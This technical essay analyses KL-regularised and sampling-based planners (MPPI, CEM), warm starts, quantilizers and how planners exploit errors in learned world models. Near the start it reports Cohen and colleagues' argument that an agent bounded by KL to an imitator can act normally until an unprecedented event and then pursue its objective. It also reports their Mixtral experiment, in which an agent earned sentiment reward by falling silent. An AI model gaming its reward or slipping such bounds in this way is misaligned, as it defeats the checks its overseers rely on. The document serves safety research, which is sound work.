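The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that assigns weight to every computable model of the demonstrator, with more weight on shorter programs. For any event that has not yet happened, there is a model in which the demonstrator behaves as before until the event and then maximizes the planner's objective. No data so far contradict this model, so the imitator must give it some weight, and the weight is substantial if the event and the objective are simple to describe. Once the event occurs, a planner can behave as this model predicts, and its total divergence from the imitator is limited by the length of a few short programs, however long it continues.

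More data help very little. Simple events stop being unprecedented as data accumulate, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also tested the idea on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The reference policy was the untuned model, and the agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment scorer rated this as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward in every exchange. The agent used much of its budget early to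 switch to silence. Staying silent then used little more, because the untuned model gave continued silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the agent learned the same behavior less completely. A language model used as a judge preferred the untuned teacher to the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 89%.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one training conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the agent was probably further from real conversations than from the model of them. As they acknowledge, the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple but not because it is optimal. Ideal imitators don't exist either, but the first point requires no idealization and applies directly to a cloned driving policy.

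Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every plausible model of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models assign probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and zero to steering over the edge, the imitator assigns zero. Its action probabilities then sum to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so any KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the demonstrator.

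Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this approach where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also accept that the method would limit how far a system can surpass its demonstrators. A car that plans ten times a second can't wait for a person, so it would need a safe default such as slowing down, though stopping is dangerous on some roads.

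### Testing the four uses on one omitted hazard

The three planning systems report task success, lap times and infractions. None of their tests deliberately leaves a hazard out of the objective, which is the case the prior is supposed to cover. The simulator and cloned policy from *SAFER* would be enough for such a test. An experimenter could remove every term that depends on traffic lights from the planner's score, including its estimate of long-run value, and count the red lights the car runs under each of the four uses and under plain Gaussian noise. The comparison should hold route completion equal, since a car that barely moves runs no red lights.

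If the first two uses only aid the search, their violation rates should approach the plain planner's as the number of samples and refinement rounds grows. If plans are drawn from the policy and followed to the end, the rate should fall towards the clone's as λ rises. With the log π term, the rate should be somewhere between the planner's and the clone's, depending on ω′/λ. At the clone's rate of 1.3 red-light violations per 100 kilometres, 5,000 simulated kilometres would include about 65 violations, enough to detect a doubling.

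The clone needs to be tested separately against the expert, in towns that the training data do not cover. If it runs many more red lights there than the expert does, staying close to the clone does not keep the controller close to the expert, and a better imitation would improve safety more than a higher temperature would.

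## How repeated iterations and warm starts add up

Some planners repeat the sampling and weighting several times before they act, and nearly all start each control step from the plan that the previous step produced. A prior limits how hard a planner optimizes only while the planner keeps measuring its departure from that prior, so whether these repeated updates make it optimize harder depends on what happens to the prior between them.

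### A single update

Suppose a plan is one action u with the quadratic predicted cost

S(u) = ½h(u − u*)²,

where h is the curvature and u* the best action. The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation σ, and u* lies 10σ away. The temperature is such that hσ²/λ = 0.25. Samples are unlimited, so sampling error plays no part.

The tilted distribution is again Gaussian, with a variance of 0.8σ². By the formula of Fazlyab and colleagues for quadratic costs, one update closes 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the gap and moves the centre to 2σ. This displacement amounts to 2 nats. (The narrower width adds about 0.01 nats, which the figures below leave out.) The cost at the centre falls by 4.5λ, from 12.5λ to 8λ, and the penalty is 2λ.

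### Moving the samples but keeping the prior

For its second update, the planner draws samples around 2σ, because low-cost plans are more common there. If it still wants the tilt of the original prior, it has to allow for having sampled from a different distribution. Importance sampling does this by multiplying each weight by the ratio of the prior's density to the density of the distribution that produced the sample. For samples û + ε, where û is the current plan and ε is noise with covariance Σ, that ratio is proportional to exp(−ûᵀΣ⁻¹ε). Williams and colleagues therefore add

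λûᵀΣ⁻¹ε

to the cost of each sample. This importance correction makes a sample more expensive if its noise pushes the plan further from zero and cheaper if the noise pulls it back.

With the plan at 2σ, a sample one σ further out incurs an extra penalty of 2λ. The predicted cost S falls by 2λ per σ at that point, so the two slopes cancel and the average stays at 2σ, even after a hundred updates. If the planner had started at 6σ, one exact update would have moved the plan back to 2σ.

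Refining the proposal over several rounds improves the estimate when the batch is finite. Asmar, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral Strategies*, do this within each control step and compute the control from the last batch. In simulations that included several cars on a track, their method outperformed MPPI with fewer samples, and its advantage grew with the number of action dimensions. The rounds must run one after another, so the method loses some of the speed of parallel hardware. Asmar and colleagues also suggest using one λ to explore in the early rounds and a more selective one for the final control. With an exact correction, only the last λ would affect the target. Their published algorithm corrects for the moved centre but not for a refitted covariance, so it preserves the target exactly only if the covariance stays the same.

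*Soft MPCritic* (Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah, 2026) spreads the repetition over an entire training run. Its planner uses a learned value function to estimate costs beyond the planning horizon, and training that function requires running MPPI from many stored states. The method stores a plan with each state and refines it whenever training returns to that state, using only about 10% of the samples that online control uses. A plan may be updated many times this way, but the weights always include the correction for a fixed prior centred on zero, so the target changes only when the learned model or value function changes.

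Even with a fixed target, the cap of M on the density ratio no longer holds once the M samples stop coming from the prior. A low-temperature planner may then find plans in its target that have very high density ratios and that a single batch from the prior would almost certainly have missed.

### Tilting the result again

A planner could instead adopt the whole tilted distribution as its new prior, including the narrower width. The next update multiplies by exp(−S/λ) again, and after K updates the result is

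Q_K ∝ P exp(−KS/λ).

K updates at temperature λ give the same distribution as tilting the original prior once at temperature λ/K. For the five steering plans, ten updates at λ = 10 produce exactly the weights for λ = 1, and plan A's share rises from 27% to 66%.

In the quadratic example, ten updates leave 29% of the gap and put the centre about 26 nats from the original prior. Progress slows because the distribution narrows as it moves. The first update closes 20% of the remaining gap and the tenth closes only 7%.

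Planners that refit both the mean and the width to their weighted samples, without a correction, compound their selection in roughly this way, and in exactly this way if the cost is quadratic. CEM does something similar, since the best tenth of the best tenth is the best hundredth. With DINO-WM's settings of 30 elites out of 300 and 30 iterations, the final share would be 10⁻³⁰ if each refitted distribution reproduced its elites perfectly. A Gaussian doesn't reproduce them perfectly, so 10⁻³⁰ isn't a real density ratio, but the 10% elite fraction is still probably a poor guide to how selective the whole search is.

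### Recentring with fresh noise

Standard MPPI moves the centre of the sampling distribution and keeps its width fixed. If it also omits the correction, each update uses the last plan as the prior and samples around it with new noise of standard deviation σ. Each update then closes 20% of the remaining gap, so 0.8^K of the original gap is left after K updates. The table gives the remaining gap under each of the three rules, with the displacement from the original prior in brackets.

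| Updates | Prior kept fixed | Whole result tilted again | Centre moved, width kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% (2 nats) | 80% (2 nats) | 80% (2 nats) |
| 2 | 80% (2 nats) | 67% (5.6 nats) | 64% (6.5 nats) |
| 5 | 80% (2 nats) | 44% (15 nats) | 33% (23 nats) |
| 10 | 80% (2 nats) | 29% (26 nats) | 11% (40 nats) |
| 20 | 80% (2 nats) | 17% (35 nats) | 1% (49 nats) |

A single tilt of the original prior would need a temperature of about λ/33 to move the centre as far as ten recentred updates do, and about λ/340 to match twenty. Tilting the whole resulting distribution again at each update lowers the effective temperature in proportion to the number of updates, but recentring lowers it exponentially.

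Each update still carries a penalty of λ per nat, but only for the distance from the planner's last centre. The first three steps are 2σ, 1.6σ and 1.28σ long, and all ten add up to 5.5 nats. KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a series of short steps incurs a much smaller total penalty than one long step to the same place. Measured from the original prior, the planner has moved 40 nats to reduce the trajectory cost by 12.4λ. With a fixed prior, the penalty for that move would be 40λ, far more than the reduction, and the planner would have stopped at 2σ.

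With recentring, the planner reaches the optimum at any positive temperature λ, as Yi and colleagues proved for quadratic costs, and λ affects only how quickly it gets there. Raising the temperature tenfold increases the number of updates needed to get equally close from ten to about 90.

The influence of the starting plan fades at the same rate. If a trained policy supplies the first centre, as in some of the planners described earlier, a recentred search retains 11% of that starting position after ten updates. The policy can still determine which of several valleys the search enters.

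### Zero control or the current plan as the base

Williams and colleagues use a mixing parameter, α, to move between these extremes. They centre the base distribution on αû, where û is the current plan. This reduces the coefficient of the importance correction from λ to γ = λ(1 − α). Setting α = 0 centres the base on zero control and favours low energy, while α = 1 centres it on the current plan and favours smooth motion.

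Repeated updates then settle at the point where the slope of the cost balances a pull of strength γ towards zero. For a quadratic cost, this point is exactly the mean of the original prior tilted at temperature γ.

| α | γ | Where repeated updates settle | Displacement from zero control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ | 2.0σ | 2 nats |
| 0.5 | λ/2 | 3.3σ | 5.6 nats |
| 0.9 | λ/10 | 7.1σ | 26 nats |
| 0.95 | λ/20 | 8.3σ | 35 nats |
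| 1 | 0 | 10σ | 50 nats |

The temperature λ controls how selective each update is, and γ controls how far the plan eventually departs from zero. If an operator raises λ and leaves γ alone, the planner converges more slowly, but to the same plan. This result is exact only for quadratic costs. If the cost has several local minima, λ can also affect which one the planner ends up in.

### What current software does

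Nav2, a navigation system for robots that run the ROS 2 software framework, has separate settings for temperature and gamma. The defaults in *optimizer.cpp* are one update per control step, 1,000 samples, a temperature of 0.3 and a gamma of 0.015. These values imply α = 0.95. For a quadratic cost, the plan would settle as if the temperature were 0.015, a twentieth of the configured value. Nav2's controls are velocities, so the fixed prior is a robot standing still.

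Nav2's user guide, *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller*, recommends leaving the number of iterations at one and using larger batches instead. It describes gamma as a trade-off between smoothness at high values and low energy at low values, and advises that it probably won't need changing. In the code, however, a higher gamma pushes the plan towards low energy. It increases the penalty on noise that points the same way as the plan, which pulls the plan towards zero velocity. An operator who followed the guide and lowered gamma to save energy would weaken the only term that ties the plan to a fixed prior.

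Most planners for learned models have no penalty for distance from an earlier distribution. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) describes a system that learns a world model and plans in it with a method it calls MPPI. At each decision, the system repeats its search a fixed number of times, updating the mean and width of a Gaussian to maximize expected return, and then executes an action drawn from the final Gaussian. The objective does not include the penalty. Some candidate action sequences come from a learned policy, but that policy is itself trained to maximize the predicted value, so it would be a weak check on errors in that prediction.

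In the update rule given in the notes *TD-MPC Series* (2024), this family of planners keeps the candidates with the highest returns, weights them by exp(κ × return) and refits the mean and width to them. *TD-MPC Series* calls κ a temperature, but it acts as 1/λ. A Mintlify documentation page for the robot-learning library LeRobot lists 6 iterations for the original TD-MPC, each with 512 Gaussian samples, 51 samples from the policy and 50 elites. The MPPI planner in TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, also has settings for the number of optimization steps and the number of top candidates. In this software, "MPPI" means something close to CEM with exponential weights.

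Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, also treat MPPI as a variant of CEM. They compared planners in latent world models, which they call JEPA-WMs, and recommend CEM for both simulated navigation and real manipulation. Their planner refines its samples over several rounds, and its cost function has no penalty for departing from an earlier distribution.

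| Planner | Updates per control step | What each update changes | Pull towards a fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car of Williams and colleagues | 1 | Centre | λ(1 − α) |
| Nav2 | 1 | Centre | 0.015 |
| TD-MPC in LeRobot | 6 | Centre and width | None |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 10 | Centre and width | None |
| DINO-WM on Push-T | 30 | Centre and width | None |

In the last three, the temperature or elite fraction limits each update but not the total departure from the initial distribution, which depends on the number of iterations and how quickly the width shrinks. LeRobot's TD-MPC sets a minimum standard deviation of 0.05. Once the width reaches that minimum, the search continues to recentre in short steps.

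### How warm starts carry the pressure forward

Nav2 updates its plan once per control step and carries the plan over to the next step, so the updates accumulate. By default, a plan has 56 actions, each lasting 0.05 seconds. If the controller runs at 20 hertz, the plan shifts forward by one action at every step, so an action that enters at the far end goes through about 56 updates before the robot executes it. On the car of Williams and colleagues, with a horizon of 2.5 seconds and 40 updates a second, an action goes through about 100 updates.

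When Nav2 shifts the plan, it fills the empty last position with a copy of the action before it, which has already been through earlier updates. The guide's sample configuration pairs a 30-hertz controller with 0.05-second actions. With those settings, the current code doesn't shift the plan, so each position continues from its last value until something resets the planner.

If the planning problem never changed, 56 recentred updates would leave less than a thousandth of one percent of the gap in the quadratic example. In practice, the problem keeps changing as the robot moves, its sensors correct its position estimate, and new stretches of road come within the horizon. If the best action moves away by 1σ per control step, a recentred planner that closes 20% of the gap at each step stays 4σ behind.

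These changes give some protection against short-lived errors. Suppose a bad camera image creates a false optimum 10σ away, and better images remove it after three control steps. By then the recentred planner has moved 4.9σ towards it, a displacement of 12 nats, and it starts back at the next update. If the false optimum had lasted 56 steps, the planner would have reached it.

New observations help much less when the error is in the cost function. If the racing car's designers left the marshals out of the cost, the planner uses the same incomplete cost after every measurement, and each update moves the plan further in the same wrong direction. A learned model that is wrong about a manoeuvre in the same way at every step has a similar effect. Warm starts therefore accumulate pressure towards the errors that measurement does not remove.

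Williams and colleagues noticed a different problem with warm starts. A strong disturbance can make the last plan useless, and all the samples around it may lead to states the car can't recover from. They draw fewer than 1% of the trajectories around zero control so that the planner can find a new starting point. With the proper importance weights, these samples don't bias the estimate. They also don't hold the search near zero control, because they get a large share of the weight only if their costs are low enough.

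Nav2 goes further and resets the entire plan to zero when its cost functions report a failure. Unlike standard MPPI, it also simulates the averaged plan, and a validator can reject the result and trigger the same reset. The reset erases all the accumulated displacement, but only after a failure the software can detect. If the cost function doesn't account for a marshal, a plan that endangers the marshal would not trigger the reset.

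### Caps multiply over an episode

Departures also add up over a series of decisions, even if each decision is measured from the right prior. Suppose a planner makes T independent decisions, and in each of them no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so the density ratio of the sequence can be as high as

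(1/q)^T = q^(−T).

With q = 0.1, the cap of 10 on each decision compounds to ten billion over ten decisions. For example, a delivery robot might end up on a motorway if it takes the less usual turning at ten junctions in a row. The base takes each of those turnings one time in ten, so it reaches the motorway once in ten billion trips. If each turning has the lowest predicted cost at its junction, a 0.1-quantilizer reaches the motorway every time without exceeding its cap of 10 at any junction.

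Harm that arises separately in each decision doesn't grow this fast. If the base has an expected hidden cost of 0.001 per decision, regardless of what came before, ten decisions have an expected hidden cost of 0.01 under the base and at most 0.1 under the quantilizer, so the ratio is still at most 10. Only harm that depends on a combination of choices, or on a situation that earlier choices created, can reach the much larger factor.

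An operator can cap the density ratio for the whole episode, but dividing that cap among many decisions gives up much of the possible reduction in cost. For an overall cap of 100 over 100 decisions, each decision gets a cap of 100^(1/100), or about 1.047, so the planner can discard only the worst 4.5% of its options each time. If the costs are independent and normal with standard deviation s, this lowers the expected cost by about 0.1s per decision, or 9.9s in total. A quantilizer that drew from the best 1% of complete episodes would lower it by 26.7s under the same overall cap, but it would have to choose all 100 actions at the start and could not respond to later events.

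KL divergence is easier to divide because the divergences of independent decisions add. A budget of log 100, or 4.6 nats, leaves 0.046 nats for each of the 100 decisions. Exponential weighting then saves 30.3s in total, exactly what it would save by tilting complete episodes with the same budget, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The drawback, described earlier, is that a limit of a few nats protects only weakly against rare disasters.

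### What the remedies cost

The direct remedy is to keep the full correction, with γ = λ, and a fixed prior. More updates then cannot move the target further away, but the plan stays near whatever the prior is centred on. For Nav2 that is a stationary robot, which makes this prior a poor choice for a delivery robot.

The full correction also makes sampling harder. Suppose a Nav2 robot plans to drive at 0.4 metres per second, with the default noise of 0.2 metres per second on each of its 56 actions. At the default gamma, the correction changes the logarithm of a sample's weight by about 0.75 for each standard deviation of its random variation. With γ = λ, the change would be 15, a factor of about three million in the weight. Unless the other costs balanced this, one or two samples would get nearly all the weight. A prior centred on sensible driving would reduce both problems, but the planner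 would need the density of that prior at every plan it samples.

A second possibility is a total KL budget. After every update, the planner measures how far its current centre is from the original one and moves it back if the distance exceeds the budget. In the quadratic example, a budget of 8 nats stops the centre at 4σ, regardless of λ and the number of updates. Unlike a penalty per nat, a budget doesn't allow a larger departure when the benefit is greater, so it can block an emergency swerve that a planner with a fixed prior and a low λ would have made.

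The period the budget covers also matters. A car that replans 40 times a second makes 2,400 decisions a minute, which add up to 24 nats even at 0.01 nats each. If the operator sets one budget for a whole trip, the planner can use most of it on a single early change, as Cohen and colleagues' language-model agent did when it switched to silence. A separate budget for each decision prevents this but also rules out a large departure when one might be needed.

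Using fewer iterations is simpler and saves computing time, but it lowers predicted performance somewhat. Fazlyab and colleagues, for example, reduced cost by 9% with extra updates. In learned models, however, extra iterations can also lower the success rate. With a warm start, one iteration per control step still updates each action dozens of times. To limit each action to one update, the operator would have to discard the plan and start from the original prior at every control step.

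Cold starts are rarely practical with Gaussian noise, because a batch drawn from the prior needs roughly e^KL samples to represent a tilted distribution well. If each of the 56 actions in a plan has to move by 2 nats, or 112 nats in total, the planner would need more than 10⁴⁸ samples. Warm starts avoid this by spreading the search over many control steps. A cold start becomes feasible when the prior already produces good complete plans, as a trained policy may, because a useful plan is then only a few nats away.

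## Whether a softer search exploits learned models less

Extra iterations should help a planner whose model is accurate, but a trained network makes errors that differ from plan to plan. When the planner selects the plans with the lowest predicted costs, it also tends to select plans whose costs the network underestimates, which is usually called model exploitation. A higher temperature makes the selection less strict, but whether this reduces the damage depends on which plans the network gets wrong.

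### Why the chosen plan disappoints

Let S(a) be the predicted cost of plan a and C(a) its true cost. Suppose the model is unbiased for every fixed plan, so that S(a) equals C(a) on average over the randomness of training. Let â be the plan with the lowest predicted cost and a* the plan with the lowest true cost. Since S(â) ≤ S(a*),

C(â) − S(â) ≥ C(â) − S(a*).

Now average both sides over the randomness of training. The plan a* is fixed, so the average of S(a*) is C(a*), and

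E[C(â) − S(â)] ≥ E[C(â)] − C(a*) ≥ 0.

The left side is the average amount by which the chosen plan's true cost exceeds its predicted cost. The middle is the expected regret, or how much worse the chosen plan is than the best one on average. So even if a model is unbiased for every fixed plan, it underestimates the cost of the plan chosen using it by at least the expected regret, on average. This is the optimizer's curse, which *SAFER* credits to Smith and Winkler (2006).

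In a small example, 100 plans all have a true cost of 100, and their predicted costs have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 10. The planner either picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost or draws one with probability proportional to its exponential weight.

| Selection rule | Average predicted cost of the selected plan | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted cost | 75 | 100 |
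| Exponential, λ = 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Exponential, λ = 20 | 95 | 100 |
| Exponential, λ = 100 | 99 | 100 |

A higher temperature makes the prediction for the selected plan more accurate, but doesn't make the plan better. Reporting only the gap between predicted and true cost can hide this, because an operator can always shrink the gap by selecting less strongly for low predicted cost.

If the true costs differ too, softening can make the chosen plan worse. Suppose the true costs are normal with a standard deviation of 10, and the errors are as before. Half of any predicted saving is then real. With unlimited samples, a plan drawn at λ = 20 has a predicted cost 10 below average and a true cost 5 below. At λ = 10, the predicted cost is 20 below average and the true cost is 10 below. The lower temperature gives a larger gap between predicted and true cost but also a better plan, so the optimizer's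 curse alone is no reason to raise λ.

The argument for a higher temperature holds only if model errors are dominant among the plans with the lowest predicted costs. Suppose the model correctly predicts the costs of ordinary plans, which are normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, but one plan in a thousand has a predicted cost of 50 and a true cost of 300.

| λ | Chance of drawing a mispredicted plan | Average predicted cost | Average true cost |
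|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 58 | 245 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 87 | 107 |
| 20 | 1.1% | 95 | 97 |
| 50 | 0.27% | 98 | 98.5 |
| Prior | 0.1% | 100 | 100.2 |

Here the best temperature is about 20. At lower temperatures, mispredicted plans add more to the true cost than the stronger selection removes, while at higher ones the planner misses real reductions in cost. Whether this matters in practice depends on whether learned models make errors like these.

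### Longer searches in released world models

Tian and colleagues tested this on released latent world models. They used DINO-WM for 148 problems in Wall, where the agent has to go through a door. They used LeWM for 200 problems in TwoRoom, a similar navigation task, and 200 in Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. CEM drew 300 samples in each of 30 iterations and refitted its Gaussian to the 30 best. After every iteration, they executed all 25 actions of the current plan from the starting state, without replanning.

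| Task | Highest success rate during the search | Success rate after 30 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Cube | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| TwoRoom | 0.80 | 0.77 |

On Wall, success peaked after 11 iterations and fell to 0.28 by iteration 60. The predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on the three tasks. The true cost, the planner's objective computed from the frame the simulator reached, fell early in the search and then rose.

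Another measurement on Wall comes closest to the condition in the example above. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By iteration 20 this fell to 44%, so more than half of the predicted difference CEM was selecting for was error.

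The paper calls a plan "adversarial" if it succeeds in the model's prediction but fails in the simulator. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems on which the last iteration's plan fails, counting only problems for which at least one iteration produced a working plan. For MPPI, the mean plan was executed in this test.

| Model and task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
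| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| LeWM, Cube | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |

For CEM alone, the rate with LeWM was 47% on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, and 8% on Push-T. It was 6% on Push-T with JEPA-WM, and zero on both Push-T and a maze task with DINO-WM. The harm from a long search therefore varies greatly between tasks, even with the same model and planner.

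The adversarial rate probably overstates exploitation because it also counts lucky solutions. If a plan happens to pass through the goal region on its way elsewhere, it counts as a solution that the planner later lost. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at one iteration or another but never more than about 83 at the same iteration. The final plans solved 58, so the net loss from the peak was about 25, much less than the 64 in the table. Tian and colleagues point out that the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the successful one on every problem where they could compare the two. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because predicted costs fall throughout the search anyway. The rising true cost and the drop from 85% to 44% are stronger evidence of exploitation.

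MPPI did no better than CEM in any of the four pairs and clearly worse on Wall, so exponential weights alone do not protect against exploiting the learned model. But the experiment varies the number of iterations, not the temperature. More iterations of refitting act somewhat like a lower temperature, as the previous section showed, but they also move and narrow the region the planner samples from. A planner with a fixed prior and a low λ might fail in other ways.

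### What the failing plans exploited

Tian and colleagues traced the problem on Wall to the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates, although nothing looked wrong in validation. It predicts only half the change in position that an action causes. The adversarial plans used actions that were too large.

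Fine-tuning the model on positions corrected with the simulator raised CEM's success from 0.39 to 0.82 and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. Corrections read from the images alone worked about as well, at 0.85 and 3%. The same fine-tuning on the original labels reached only 0.42 on a set of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the corrections rather than the extra training. The largest decline in these experiments was therefore caused by an ordinary data error that no change to the planner would have revealed.

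Limiting the actions to the range of the training data was a partial remedy. On Wall, it raised success to 0.52 and lowered the adversarial rate to 37%. On Cube, where only 3% of the actions were out of range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16% and success fell from 0.64 to 0.61. The failed plans on Cube combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

Failing plans are also hard to tell from working ones. On problems that CEM had solved at some iteration, Tian and colleagues tested scores for separating later plans that still worked from those that didn't. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

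| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Scores based on the planned actions reached 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube. The predicted end of a failing plan looks normal because the planner searched for actions whose predicted end resembles the goal, and the goal is a normal image. So an operator can't run the search at a low temperature, look at the predicted future and raise λ only when something seems wrong.

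Replanning corrects some of the errors from a bad plan because the next search starts from the agent's actual state. Under the released protocol for Wall, which stops each search after ten iterations, CEM solved 54% of the problems with its first plan and 88% by its second. Replanning helps little when the first plan causes damage that a later plan can't undo.

### Reading the actions back

Their remedy changes the cost function without softening the selection. A small network, trained on recorded data, predicts the sum of the five actions between two consecutive latent states. It predicts only the sum because many sequences of five actions connect the same two states. On TwoRoom, it predicted the sums almost perfectly, while a version trained to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

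During planning, this network reads the sums back from the predicted states of every candidate. The penalty r is the mean squared difference between those sums and the ones in the plan. With c for the predicted cost, the planner minimizes

c + β (σ_c / σ_r) r,

where σ_c and σ_r are the standard deviations of the two terms over the current candidates, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Tian and colleagues call this the round-trip check. It added between 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time. These are the success rates of the final plan without replanning, with MPPI now executing a sampled plan:

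| Model and task | Planner | Alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 |

With replanning, the check raised success on Cube from 0.70 to 0.81 but made almost no difference on Wall (0.88 and 0.89). The last two rows suggest that it can also hurt performance for planners whose adversarial rate was already low. Tian and colleagues recommend not adding the check to those planners.

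Early stopping is a useful comparison for the temperature because it also limits how hard the planner selects. CEM solved 56% of Wall problems when stopped at the iteration that did best on those same test problems, and 76% when it ran all 30 iterations with the check. On Cube, the figures were 68% and 79%. Hard selection did little harm once the cost included a sign of the model's errors, whereas stopping early lost good plans along with bad ones. A higher λ has the same weakness because it discounts every predicted reduction in cost equally, whether or not the reduction is real.

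### Experiments that vary the weighting

Three works vary the strength of the exponential weights in planners with learned models. In *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, Fu and Ning (2026) varied only MPPI's temperature, from 0.25 to 512, in LeWM and two retrained versions of it. They used 128 samples, 30 iterations, four tasks and 150 episodes per setting. They describe both extremes as harmful, because very low temperatures make the updates noisy and very high ones let poor candidates dilute the average. Success is fairly stable across a broad range in between.

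The chosen temperatures were 4 for Push-T, 64 for Cube and Reacher, and 128 for TwoRoom. With DINO-WM, they were 0.015 for Push-T and 0.000005 for Wall. Knowing which temperature suits one learned model is practically no help in choosing one for another, even when the task is the same.

In *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019), a robot hand had to manipulate two Baoding balls, and the planner multiplied predicted rewards by a factor that acts as 1/λ. Medium values of this factor worked best. The hand barely moved when the weights were too soft, and it moved aggressively and often dropped the balls when the weights were too hard. Of the three results, this one most strongly suggests exploitation, because a planner with an accurate model and enough samples should foresee a dropped ball. It doesn't prove exploitation, because hard weights also make the plan change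 abruptly from one batch to the next, which could be enough to drop a ball even under a perfect model.

Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020), in *Model-Based Offline Planning*, trained every component of their planner, MBOP, from logs alone. That should be the worst case for exploitation, since no new data corrects the model afterwards. They varied the weighting factor and the planning horizon on three simulated tasks, and performance dropped only near extreme values. However, they used the full datasets, which make the model most accurate. MBOP also drew every candidate from a cloned policy with added noise, so few candidates were far from the logged data. Under those conditions, one would expect the temperature to matter little.

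None of these experiments shows how the gap between predicted and true cost changes with λ, so they can't separate exploitation from sampling noise. The theory doesn't settle this either, because Lei and colleagues give guarantees for finite samples and positive temperatures but leave model uncertainty to future work.

### A sweep that would settle it

The missing experiment would modestly extend what Tian and colleagues did. For their Wall problems, they have two versions of the same model, one trained on the wrong positions and one fine-tuned on corrected ones. An experimenter could run MPPI in both over a wide range of temperatures, execute each plan and record its predicted cost, true cost and success. Planning directly in the simulator would add a version with no model error.

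The prior should stay fixed, with importance weights to correct for any movement of the samples. Otherwise a higher λ mostly slows the search down, as the quadratic examples of the previous section showed, and the result would repeat what the iteration counts already tell. The number of samples should vary too, because the two explanations for failure at low λ then make opposite predictions:

| Cause of failure at low λ | With the corrected model or the simulator | With more samples |
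|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Failure remains | Failure shrinks |
| Model exploitation | Failure mostly disappears | Failure stays or grows |

Even a clear sign of exploitation would not show whether a high λ is a good remedy. To test that, the experimenter has to compare plans with the same predicted cost, some from a soft search with many samples and others from a hard search that stopped early. If their true costs are the same, raising the temperature is just another way to optimize less. If the soft search's plans have lower true costs, it has avoided errors that the hard search did not.

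A success rate over 148 problems has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a fall as large as the one from 0.56 to 0.39 would be detectable. Testing several temperatures on LeWM would take little compute. Fu and Ning measured 1.85 seconds per episode for two MPPI searches with 3,840 simulated plans each. At that speed, testing ten temperatures on 200 Cube problems would take about half an hour of planning per model version.

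### Changing the model or the candidates

An older remedy is to train several networks and distrust plans on which their predictions disagree. In the Baoding experiments, ensembles helped most early in training, when a single network could overfit and make overconfident predictions. On Wall, Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five predictors and raised CEM's success from 0.39 to 0.61. The penalty fell short of the round-trip check, probably in part because networks trained on the same wrong positions can make the same wrong prediction.

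How a planner combines the members of an ensemble matters as much as having an ensemble. *Model-based Generalization under Parameter Uncertainty using Path Integral Control* (Abraham, Handa and colleagues, 2020) ran MPPI over a set of physics simulators with different masses, friction and joint positions, and updated the probability of each simulator as the robot gathered data. It applied the exponential to each simulator's cost before averaging, so a plan can get a large weight because its cost is low in a single simulator, just as the gamble in an earlier section got a large weight because of one good outcome.

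A higher temperature weakens this bias, but averaging the simulators' costs before weighting the trajectories removes it at any temperature. MBOP is closer to this second approach because it averages the rewards predicted by all its networks before weighting, although each simulated trajectory follows only one network.

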